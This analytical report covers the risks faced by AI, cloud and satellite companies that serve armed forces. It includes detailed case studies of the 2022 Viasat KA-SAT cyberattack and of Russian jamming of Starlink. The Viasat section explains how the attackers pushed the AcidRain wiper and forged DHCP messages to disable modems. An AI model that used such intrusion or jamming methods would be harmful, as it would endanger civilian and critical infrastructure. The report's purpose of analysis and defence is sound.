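# Security, Political and Cyber Risks to AI, Cloud and Satellite Companies That Support Military Operations

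## How commercial technology firms came to support military operations

Commercial technology companies supply armed forces with satellite connections, data storage, computing power and artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these products began as civilian ones, and the companies still sell them to banks, shops, hospitals and individuals. Armed forces buy them because they work well and because building their own would take years. These sales may give the buyer's enemies a reason to bomb the company's buildings, steal its designs or turn its staff and the public against it. The buyer may also begin to make demands of the company.

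Governments paid for much of the older military technology and specified what it should do. Industry, by contrast, pays for most AI and develops it for civilian uses, according to Bowne (2023) in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms, who regarded the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) as an attractive customer despite contracting rules that he counts among the main obstacles. The Pentagon has since loosened its buying procedures. It prefers Other Transaction Authority agreements, which skip much of the usual procedure (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). One expert quoted there thinks these agreements also make favouritism easy.

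Technology companies also relaxed their own restrictions on military use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned military uses in its terms of service until 2024, and Google dropped a comparable promise a year later, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

Some developers never decided to support military operations, but other companies adapted their technology for that purpose. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a demonstration of an automated battlefield assistant by Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Palantir had taken a free, openly published language model from the research group EleutherAI, tuned it and given it live battlefield data, and the system proposed courses of action. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI had intended its model for war.

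### What each kind of firm supplies

Satellite firms sell communication links and images. A government can use a satellite link to keep communicating after an enemy has wrecked local cables and masts. *Commercial Technology Infrastructure Emerges as a Modern Conflict Target* (2026), an analysis by the security consultancy Crisis24, credits commercial satellite and cloud services with helping to keep Ukrainian government services running after Russian attacks degraded local networks. Trusilo and Danks mention imagery from Maxar, an American satellite company, in the same war.

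Cloud firms rent out storage and computing in large data centres. An army with thousands of drones, cameras and radio receivers collects more data than its own computers can store or compare. Armed forces use rented capacity to train and run AI, merge data from different sensors, watch territory and choose targets, according to *Clouds of war* (2026) from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). UNIDIR considers commercial providers the only organisations now able to manage data on that scale.

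AI firms supply models that staff officers and analysts use to summarise intelligence, compare plans and write software. Some uses are closer to combat. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used a model from Anthropic for "target identification" during the bombing of Iran in 2026.

Some of these services depend on others. A large model runs in a data centre, and a unit in the field reaches the data centre over a network that may include a satellite. If the data centre or the network fails, the unit loses access to the model.

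### The main contracts

The Pentagon's largest cloud purchase is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, awarded in December 2022 to Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The companies provide computing, storage, data analysis and portable devices for use near the front, at every classification level. Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported the value as $9 billion, which is a ceiling. The Pentagon committed no money at the award, as HSToday noted, and pays as it places orders. By July 2025 the orders came to roughly $1.7 billion, about a fifth of the ceiling, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Expands JWCC Next to Include Nontraditional Cloud and AI Vendors* (2025). The successor contract is larger, at $21.6 billion, and has a ten-year ordering period, with offers due by 6 October 2026, according to GovConWire's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability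 UCM Core IDIQ*.

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", and that these prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks.

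On 1 May 2026 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026), the Pentagon announced AI agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names them as SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, which is for information up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and the higher Impact Level 7.

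It is harder to tell how much the armed forces depend on this technology. The War Department counts 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and hundreds of thousands of "agents", programs that carry out tasks on their own. But user counts are weak evidence of dependence. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official reports being unable to build agents on the platform at all, and needing four hours on government systems for work that took 20 minutes on a private subscription at home. Better evidence comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who told reporters that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's, and called this a mistake. By September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

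The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked for the defence work of nine AI firms in the last fiscal year. It included only firms that had recent awards from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) or held large stakes in companies that did, so the total leaves out much of the industry.

### How they differ from arms makers

Unlike a factory that makes artillery shells, which has one kind of customer, a data centre may hold a ministry's files and a supermarket's stock list on the same machines. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that cloud firms often separate military from civilian data by software alone, through access controls and virtual partitions. This separation does not protect civilian data if a missile hits the shared hardware. UNIDIR notes that these commercial facilities have contingency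 plans for natural disasters but were not designed to withstand military attack, whereas the big defence contractors may already have procedures for assessing such risks.

Technology companies sell to almost anyone, whereas arms makers sell to governments, usually under export licences from their own government. Technology companies also recruit engineers from all over the world, including people whose home countries are on the other side of a dispute and people who object to the war their employer is supporting. Their facilities are spread across many countries too, so an army's data may be stored in a neutral one. UNIDIR warns that an enemy who wants to cut off that data might feel compelled to strike there.

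Armed forces also depend more on technology firms after the sale than they do on arms makers. Arms makers often service their products for decades, but an army can keep firing a howitzer after its maker has closed, whereas it cannot keep using a satellite network that the operator has switched off. AI suppliers are even more closely involved. The 2025 contracts provide for "iterative refinement" of the models and for a two-way exchange in which the companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats. A later amendment with OpenAI, dated 27 February 2026, allows the company's engineers to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, Pentagon guidance of October 2026 also requires suppliers to answer within 15 business days when the department complains that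 a model's output breaks federal rules on accuracy and political neutrality.

### Four kinds of exposure

The most obvious danger is an attack on the service, by missile, sabotage or wiper (malicious software that destroys data or disables devices). Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 disrupted banks and payment platforms across the region. If the same machines also run military work, an outage can leave a headquarters without messages, maps or analysis during an operation.

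Theft causes harm more slowly. An AI company's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. If the weights are stolen, the company loses its lead over competitors and its country loses a military advantage, because a rival's armed forces can use the model without paying for the research and can search it for weaknesses.

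Pressure on staff and public standing includes petitions by employees, threats against engineers by strangers, and influence operations by foreign governments. Influence operations are coordinated attempts to sway opinion by people who hide who they are or whom they work for. It would be wrong to treat an employee with a conscience as a hostile agent, but the two may have a similar effect on supply. If engineers leave, or directors give up a contract to end a scandal, the armed forces lose the people who know how the system works.

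A company's own government can hurt it too. The US government can designate a company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from specified federal contracts on national security grounds. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in March 2026 after the company insisted on limits to military use. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, though Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Such a designation reduces the company's revenue and forces the armed forces to spend months replacing a product already built into their systems. Whether the replacement is worse, and by how much, is open to dispute. Michael told Vincent that users of Maven, a military data platform from Palantir, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better, but he speaks for the department that ordered the change.

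### Military objectives and direct participation

Two terms from the law of war determine when a company's property or employees may become lawful targets. The first is "military objective". Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, objects qualify only if they "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action" and if destroying, capturing or neutralising them offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses the same language.

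A railway bridge that carries commuters is a civilian object. If an army starts sending ammunition trains over it during an offensive, the bridge contributes to military action and destroying it would delay the ammunition, so it becomes a military objective even if commuters still use it. Once the offensive is over and the ammunition trains have stopped, it may become a civilian object again.

The same reasoning applies to a data centre, but cloud firms keep spare capacity elsewhere. If the military work can move to another building within seconds, an attacker may gain nothing by destroying the first. UNIDIR maintains that the assessment must not take such back-ups into account, but gives no argument for this. Its position seems debatable, because the treaty's test depends on the circumstances at the time, and those include a working back-up. Even if a data centre is clearly a military objective,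 the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians, which could be large if the centre also serves hospitals and banks.

For people, the term is direct participation in hostilities. Article 51(3) of the same treaty, which Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, published guidance on the phrase in 2009 and set three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

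- The act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or damage people or objects that the law protects.
- It causes that harm directly. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* paraphrases this as harm "in one step", for example as an integral part of a specific combat operation.
- The person designs it to support one side in the conflict and to damage the other.

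A civilian who drives shells to a gun that is firing at the enemy meets all three, but a worker in the factory that made the shells does not, because too many steps lie between the work and the harm.

Most technology company employees resemble the factory worker. An engineer who replaces disks in a data centre is far from any particular attack. An engineer who sits in a headquarters and adjusts a model while officers use it to pick targets that night is much closer, and Hickey and colleagues expect that an aggressive adversary would call this direct participation. The ICRC's conditions are an interpretation, and lawyers dispute where the threshold for direct participation lies. This dispute matters in practice because OpenAI's amendment involves its engineers working in combatant commands.

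### The test of causation

Whether an attack on a technology company was lawful is a separate question from why it happened. Military work is only one possible reason, since these companies are also rich, famous and in many cases American, and they hold things that criminals and competitors would want in peacetime. An attack can be attributed to a company's military work only if it would not have happened without that work. This cannot be tested directly, so the answer depends on the kind of evidence available.

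The best evidence that a company was attacked for its military work is a statement from the attacker giving that reason, though even this calls for some suspicion. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which claimed responsibility for the strikes in the Gulf, said the data centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". That claim would help the IRGC justify the strikes under Article 52(2), which limits attacks to military objectives. According to UNIDIR, no public information shows whether these data centres were contributing to military operations. The statement is therefore good evidence of how the IRGC wanted to explain the strikes, but weak evidence of what the data centres were being used for.

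The choice of target is the next best evidence of an attacker's purpose. An attacker who passes over easier or more lucrative victims to hit the company that carries military traffic probably chose it because of that traffic. This inference is weaker if the company was also the largest in the market, or the closest.

Timing is even weaker evidence that an incident is connected to a company's military work. An intrusion on the morning of an invasion suggests a connection, as does a protest in the week after a contract becomes public, but large companies face intrusions and complaints all the time, and a few will coincide with military events by chance.

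In some cases there is no evidence of any of these kinds. A thief who copies a valuable model leaves no explanation and would probably have wanted it even if the company did no military work. A link to military work is then possible but unproven.

The quality of the evidence varies greatly with the kind of exposure. Employees who sign a petition give their reasons in it, and a dispute over the terms of a military contract would be unlikely to arise without the contract. Spies and covert propagandists try to hide their identities, so their motives usually have to be inferred from the pattern of what they took or whom they attacked.

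## The attack on Viasat's satellite network, 2022

Viasat is an American company that sells satellite internet. Its KA-SAT satellite covers Europe and parts of the Middle East. In early 2022 it served 110,000 to 120,000 modems for businesses, governments, airlines and private users, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. KA-SAT also connected Ukrainian military and police units, according to government contracts seen by Reuters and cited in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled at least a third of KA-SAT's modems.

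Viasat had owned the satellite for less than a year, having bought the business in April 2021 from a partnership with the European operator Eutelsat. A Eutelsat subsidiary, Skylogic, still ran the ground equipment. Distributors sold the connections, so Viasat often did not know who was using them.

### How the attackers reached the modems

The attackers entered through a virtual private network (VPN) that gave authorised staff remote access to a control centre in Turin. On the afternoon of 23 February, someone failed several times to log in, then some hours later found a credential that worked. Viasat's chief information security officer, Mark Colaluca, gave this account at the Black Hat security conference in 2023.

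Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*, published in March 2022, attributes the attack to a misconfigured VPN appliance. The misconfiguration does not explain where the credential came from. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, Colaluca said the company still did not know. He ruled out default passwords and previously unknown software flaws, and said Viasat had looked into whether an insider was involved.

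Once inside, the intruders moved to servers that showed how many modems were online, and then to a server that delivered software to the modems, from which they could send commands that the modems would accept as coming from the network's operator. Starting at about 04:15 UTC (06:15 in Kyiv), large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes. The intruders' commands had overwritten key data in the modems' flash memory, which holds a device's software while the power is off. Viasat found no evidence that the intruders had interfered with the satellite itself.

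### AcidRain

Viasat attributed the damage to "legitimate, targeted management commands". In *AcidRain*, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Max van Amerongen of the security company SentinelOne doubted that ordinary commands could do this much harm. On 15 March someone in Italy had uploaded a program called "ukrop" to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. *AcidRain* identifies the program as a wiper built for modems and routers, and suggests that the attackers pushed it out through Viasat's management system.

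AcidRain works crudely. If it has full administrator rights, it first overwrites and deletes files. It then tries possible names for each type of storage on the device, numbered from 0 to 99, and destroys the data on any it finds. It either uses the memory's own erase functions or overwrites the data with up to 262,144 bytes of descending numbers. Finally, it restarts the device, which no longer works. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen thought that its developers either did not know the modem's software well or wanted a tool they could reuse on other equipment.

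The descending numbers matched the contents of a damaged Viasat modem, which is good evidence that AcidRain was the program used. Black Hat's *Lessons Learned from the KA-SAT Cyberattack* (2023) adds that Viasat found a distinctive pattern in the memory of affected modems within 36 hours, and later reverse-engineered the malicious program to check that it would produce the same effect.

Viasat soon confirmed the finding, telling reporters that the attackers had used a legitimate management command to run the destructive program, which reconciles the two accounts. TechTarget's *New 'AcidRain' malware may be connected to Viasat attack* reported that the company still rejected SentinelOne's description of the incident as a supply-chain attack. The disagreement seems to be mostly about wording, since both sides accept that the attackers used Viasat's own management system. Viasat's point was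 that nobody had tampered with the software it normally ships.

### The flood of traffic

Viasat's 2022 overview also mentioned a flood of malicious traffic from modems inside Ukraine, which began at about 03:02 UTC, before most of the modems failed. At Black Hat in 2023, Colaluca and Kristina Walter of the US National Security Agency (NSA) described the flood in much more detail, as a separate attack that hindered Viasat's attempts to bring customers back online.

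At one point Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes. Modems that lost their connection could not rejoin because the overloaded servers did not answer. When Viasat blocked the requests, the attackers picked out individual terminals and kept them offline.

Slowik (2024), in *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments*, explains how the attackers disconnected modems from the network. A device joining a network gets its address from a server through a protocol called DHCP. The attackers sent forged DHCP messages about a chosen modem. One version made the server reject the modem's request as invalid, another falsely indicated that a different device already had the address, and a third falsely indicated that the modem had given the address up. In each case the modem lost its connection. New versions appeared as the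 defenders blocked the old ones, so the attackers were watching and adapting.

Slowik suspects that at least two teams were involved, possibly under the same command. The wiper came through the control centre and struck once, whereas the flood came from customers' equipment and lasted for weeks. The teams do not appear to have coordinated. Slowik infers this from the techniques used and says there is no firm evidence of who ran the flood.

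The NSA had expected Russia to target defence contractors before the invasion, but Walter said an attack on a satellite internet provider "was not something we were expecting."

### The damage and the repairs

The wiper took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline. Several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine, where most of the active modems failed, and tens of thousands were elsewhere in Europe. By the end of March 2022 Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

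Accounts differ on whether the damaged modems could be saved. A British government statement of May 2022 quotes Viasat as saying that they "cannot be repaired", but Viasat's overview states that a factory reset fully restores them. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, told Reuters that the modems "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out". Some modems recovered after an over-the-air update. For customers whose modems did not, it made little difference whether repair was possible, because Viasat found it quicker to send new ones.

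Viasat reports that it had largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days. But thousands of users were still offline almost a month after the attack, according to a WIRED article that HITB reposted. Viasat eventually moved the service to new infrastructure.

The best-known damage abroad was to wind power. About 5,800 turbines made by the German company Enercon, with a combined capacity of roughly 11 gigawatts, lost their satellite links. They switched to automatic operation and kept turning, but their operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely. Around 2,000 were still disconnected almost a month later. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported no effect on the grid, because the grid operators had other means of communication. Slowik cautions that some of the turbines may have been outside Germany, and that a grid has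 less margin for other failures when its operators cannot monitor part of their generation.

Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service. A company that does not know who depends on its network cannot warn them in advance or judge how much civilian harm an attack on the network would do.

### The dispute over the military effect

Early reports suggested that the attack had badly hurt Ukraine's defence. On 15 March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that it had caused "a really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war (Euronews, 2022). He gave no details, and many listeners assumed he meant military communications.

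Zhora later told a journalist that he had not meant to say the attack had a huge impact on military communications. In Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he said the armed forces relied mainly on land lines and could still coordinate after the attack cut off their satellite backup. The journalist, who had been on the original call, checked the recording and found that Zhora had not specified whose communications were lost. A person who had worked with the Ukrainian military said it did not have enough Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much.

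Critics of this account point out that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front. If Russia jammed the soldiers' radios, satellite links were one of the few alternatives left, so losing that backup would have mattered most then. Ukrainian commanders reported severe trouble. One told the Washington Post that communications were "completely paralyzed", but he was describing jamming and did not mention Viasat.

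Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack made these problems worse, since soldiers under fire may not have been able to tell a jammed link from a dead modem. Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from the same facts. Dmitri Alperovitch called the attack perhaps the most strategically important cyber operation in the history of war, while James Lewis thought it gave Russia no military advantage.

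Bateman also notes that Ukraine had reason to present an upbeat picture of the war and that Viasat had reason to play down its losses, so Zhora's correction does not settle the matter. Still, his original remark was too vague to show a military effect, and nobody has since published a case of a unit that lost a battle, or even missed an order, because its Viasat modem failed. The outage was also fairly short for anyone who could switch to Starlink, a rival satellite service whose terminals began to reach Ukraine four days later. The evidence seems to support at most a modest effect around Kyiv in the first days.

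### What the attribution rested on

On 10 May 2022 the EU, the UK and the US jointly blamed Russia for the attack. Agence Europe's *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* (2022) describes this as the first time the EU had attributed a cyberattack to the Russian state. The EU's declaration, reproduced in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), condemns the attack for "facilitating the military aggression" but offers no technical evidence.

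The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* cites new British and American intelligence but publishes none of it. It calls Russian responsibility "almost certain" and says the Ukrainian military was probably the main target. In the American statement, *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, Blinken (2022) says the attack was meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control.

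The public could check only the attack's timing and the malware's code. AcidRain resembled part of VPNFilter, earlier malware that American authorities had traced to Russia and later to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence (the GRU). Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen had only medium confidence that the two were connected. An automated comparison put the similarity at 55%, but most of the shared code came from a standard library that any programmer might use, so the similarity alone could not prove who was responsible.

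The case for attributing AcidRain to Russia has since become stronger. In 2024 analysts found AcidPour, a newer version of the wiper that works on more kinds of device, and Ukrainian officials linked it to a group connected with Sandworm. SentinelOne also found that AcidPour shares an unusual coding technique with CaddyWiper, another wiper associated with Sandworm. The attribution now looks sound, though outsiders still have to take much of it on trust. The agreement of so many governments is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they share intelligence and may have relied on the same material.

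### Salt Typhoon

In June 2025 Bloomberg News reported that Salt Typhoon, a group that American officials link to the Chinese government, had also broken into Viasat. The group had already entered the networks of several American telephone companies to spy on their customers. Viasat acknowledged unauthorised access through a compromised device and said its investigation had found no sign that customers were affected.

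Espionage is the most likely aim, given the group's record, but no public evidence shows what the intruders wanted from Viasat or whether they took anything. They may have been interested in its government customers, or may equally have treated it as one more telecommunications company.

### Was military work the reason?

The evidence about the 2022 attack is much better, although Russia never gave a reason for it. The timing was almost certainly not a coincidence. The flood of traffic began about ten minutes after Vladimir Putin announced his "special military operation", and the intruders had started trying to log in the previous afternoon. They had working wiper malware ready. Bateman argues that coordinating such an attack with the ground and air assault would have taken considerable planning.

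The attack's timing ties it to the invasion, but Viasat might have been a target simply because it connected people in Ukraine. An invader might want to cut off everybody there, not only the army. Triolan, a Ukrainian internet provider, suffered a cyberattack at the same time, and Russian wiper malware hit dozens of Ukrainian agencies and businesses in the following months.

At first sight, the breadth of the damage supports the same conclusion. Most of the disabled modems were outside Ukraine, and the attack hit a part of the network meant for consumers. Viasat's directly managed government users kept their service. Much of the damage, including that to German wind farms and French households, was unnecessary if the attackers wanted only to cut off Ukrainian soldiers' communications.

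But this may show only that the attackers did not care. Someone who controls a management server can wipe thousands of modems as easily as ten, and sorting the military users from the rest would have taken time and risked missing some. The Danish Ministry of Defence's *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment* gives Denmark's assessment that Russia knew about the destructive effects beyond Ukraine. The flood of traffic was more selective. Colaluca said that the attackers "had specific targets in mind" and that most of the affected modems belonged to particular regions, customer groups or functions. He would not say which, and CyberScoop reported that Viasat had been unable to determine exactly which terminals the attackers were after. If a list of the modems hit by the flood were public and showed mostly military users, it would be strong evidence that the attackers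 were aiming at the military.

Zhora played down the attack's military effect, but said the attackers were "of course" going after Ukraine's military forces first. He was an official of the country under attack, but the British and American governments came to the same view, and the contracts show that the network had military users. Military use was therefore probably a main reason for the attack, though Russia might well have attacked the network without it. The military work involved was connecting Ukrainian units over a network Viasat had recently bought. It was a small part of the company's business and separate from its contracts with the American government.

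## Starlink in Ukraine and the control of commercial satellites

SpaceX, the American company that Elon Musk controls, brought its Starlink satellite internet service to Ukraine soon after the attack on Viasat. By September 2025 the country had received more than 50,000 terminals, nearly 30,000 of them from Poland, according to Mediafax's *Pană globală a rețelei Starlink*. Ukrainian soldiers use them to talk to each other, share video and fly drones. For much of the war, Russia has tried to block the signal. SpaceX and the US government have argued with Ukraine, and sometimes with each other, about where and for what purposes the Ukrainian army may use the service.

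### How the network works and where it is weak

A Starlink user sets up a small dish, called a terminal, which exchanges radio signals with a satellite about 550 km up. The satellite passes the data to a ground station connected to the internet. Newer satellites can send data to each other by laser, so a terminal still works when the satellite above it cannot reach a ground station. Each satellite soon passes out of view, so the terminal switches to another. SpaceX operates more than 11,000 satellites, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). SpaceX's software controls which terminals may connect, where, and how fast they can move before they lose the connection.

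*Temporal Risk on Satellites* (2026) reports that attackers often start with the ground networks and tools that operators use to run their satellites. The Viasat intruders started there. Terminals are another common weak point. In *Dishing out DoS* (2023), Smailes, Salkield and colleagues tested the administration interface of a Starlink router by fuzzing, or sending it many malformed requests, and found a way to knock the terminal offline. The attacker must first reach the terminal's local network, so the method might cut off a single unit but would be hard to use against a whole army.

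Russian hackers have also used malware to gather information about Starlink terminals. In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, described an attempt to infect the Android tablets that Ukrainian officers use for planning. One of the malware programs collected settings from Starlink terminals connected to the tablets. No publicly known malware has disabled Starlink terminals on the scale that AcidRain disabled Viasat's modems.

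The control software may be the most serious weakness, because every user depends on it. In July 2025 an internal software fault cut off Starlink along the entire Ukrainian front. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported the failure at 22:41 and its end at 01:05, according to Mediafax's *Pana de rețea globală a Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ucrainene*. Another outage followed in September. The July outage was an accident, but an intruder in SpaceX's control systems might be able to cause the same failure on purpose.

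### Jamming

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise. It can do this near a terminal, to block the signal coming from the satellite, or it can aim at the satellite, to block signals from the terminals below. *Don't Shoot the Messenger* (2023) judged that aiming at satellites does not scale well against Starlink, which already had more than 3,000, because the jammer has to target each one separately.

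Russia has tried to jam Starlink with a system called Volna Kupol Garant, which Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, described in June 2026. Starlink's satellites receive signals from terminals between 14 and 14.5 GHz, a band split into eight channels of 62.5 MHz. The Russians point eight dishes at a satellite, and each dish fills one channel with noise. The equipment travels on six trailers and costs about $1.5 million, according to Antena 3's *Rusia încearcă să "orbească" sateliții Starlink din Ucraina*. It protects an area of up to 20 square kilometres, roughly a square 4.5 km on each side.

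The system needs a lot of equipment to jam a small area. It can jam only one satellite at a time, so a terminal served by several may switch to another. Ukrainian forces can also find and bomb the trailers. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications*, they destroyed the first Russian system known to have jammed Starlink, near Kharkiv in 2023, and Beskrestnov recorded no mass use again until 2026. He said the jamming resumed after Ukraine began medium-range drone strikes on Russian supply lines. If he is right, Russia jammed Starlink because of how the Ukrainian army was using it.

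*Russia and China are threatening SpaceX's Starlink satellite constellation, new report finds* describes leaked American documents suggesting that Russia also used at least three installations of Tobol, a system designed to protect its own satellites, to try to jam Starlink over eastern Ukraine. From May 2024, Ukrainian troops reported outages, which military officials blamed on Russia testing new ways to disrupt the service.

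SpaceX can respond to jamming by updating the software on Starlink terminals remotely, and reportedly did so against early attempts in Ukraine. Attackers can also adapt. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) describes jammers that listen first and transmit only when they detect traffic for a particular receiver, which makes them harder to notice.

Iran has interfered with Starlink by spoofing, or sending false signals that look genuine, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, an annual American study of weapons against satellites. Many Iranians have used Starlink to get round government internet shutdowns. A state may therefore want to block the service even if no army depends on it, so military work may not be the only reason for attacks on Starlink.

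### Weapons that destroy satellites

KA-SAT is a single satellite, so a missile that hit it would end the service. Starlink has about 11,000 satellites, and if a missile destroyed one, the network would route traffic around the gap and SpaceX could launch a replacement. Russia showed in November 2021 that it could destroy a satellite in low orbit, when it hit a defunct Soviet one and created 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. But it would need an enormous number of missiles to disable Starlink this way.

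A weapon that damages many satellites at once might overcome this problem. In December 2025 the Associated Press saw findings from two NATO countries' intelligence services, which suspected that Russia was developing a "zone-effect" weapon. *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service* (Leicester, 2025) reports that the weapon would release hundreds of thousands of dense pellets into Starlink's orbits, possibly from formations of small satellites. The pellets would be only millimetres across, too small for existing systems to track, but could wreck a satellite's solar panels.

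The evidence for this weapon is thin. The agency could not verify the findings, which included no deployment date and no sign of a test. Victoria Samson, who leads the Secure World Foundation's annual study, told Leicester, "I don't buy it." Besides Starlink, the pellets would endanger other spacecraft in the same region, including Russia's own satellites and those of its main partner. As they fell, they might also hit the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station. Brigadier General Christopher Horner of Canada's Space Division, however, thought the project plausible because the US had already accused Russia of planning something worse.

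The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) maintains that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. An explosion in orbit would damage nearby satellites, and the radiation could gradually disable others far from the blast, since most commercial satellites lack protection against it.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit. The lawyer Louisa Handel-Mazzetti argues in *Beyond Nuclear* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that a pellet weapon could fall under this ban because it would also make a whole region of space unusable. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, so other lawyers may disagree. The ban covers only weapons that a state places or stations in space, so it would not apply if a missile carried the pellets up and released them immediately. The UN Charter's general limits on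 force would still apply.

Chinese researchers have also studied how to counter Starlink. In 2022 Ren Yuanzhen, a Chinese military researcher, and his colleagues called for ways to disable individual satellites and to attack the system that runs the constellation. Werner (2026), in *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems*, reports that another Chinese paper describes a powerful ground-based microwave weapon for use against satellites. A microwave beam could disrupt electronics without creating debris, so China could use it with less risk to its own spacecraft. But a published paper shows only that researchers are interested in the idea, and armed forces study many weapons they never build.

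So far, nobody has used a destructive weapon against a satellite in a war. The Secure World Foundation found that 13 countries are developing ways to attack satellites, but that only non-destructive methods, such as jamming, are in use in current conflicts.

### Russia's warnings

In a statement to a United Nations committee on 4 October 2022, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov accused the US of using civilian space equipment for military purposes in Ukraine and warned that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" could become a legitimate target for retaliation, according to TASS's *US uses space infrastructure for military purposes in Ukrainian context*. He repeated the warning later that month and explicitly mentioned commercial satellites. In 2025, according to the Space Force, Russia told international regulators that European satellites helping Ukraine's military were also legitimate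 targets.

These statements are good evidence that military use is the reason for the threat, because Russia gives that reason itself. They are less convincing as a legal argument, because "retaliation" suggests punishment for helping Ukraine, whereas Article 52(2) requires each satellite itself to qualify as a military objective. A Starlink satellite carrying drone signals over the front might well qualify at that moment, but minutes later it may be serving households in another country.

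Russia's behaviour in orbit also suggests an interest in Ukraine's suppliers. According to the Space Force, in May 2026 Russia burned a lot of fuel to move four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that Ukraine used for intelligence. Russia appears to have chosen the satellite because of its military use, but the manoeuvre may have been meant for spying or intimidation. The Space Force also has a reason to publicise threats that justify its budget.

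### Coverage near Crimea and Kherson, 2022

In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea lost their Starlink connection near the coast. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage there. Musk replied that coverage had never been on, and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then accepted Musk's version.

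The drones failed either way, but refusing to extend a service is less serious than withdrawing one that troops already rely on. Reuters later reported that Musk withdrew service in 2022 by ordering a temporary shutdown over the Kherson region while Ukraine was trying to retake it. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. Nobody has published the order itself, so the claim rests on Reuters' sources.

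In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had never intended Starlink for combat and had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using it with drones, according to Vesti.bg's *Русия търси алтернатива на Starlink за комуникациите на фронта* (2026). Ukraine continued to use it with drones.

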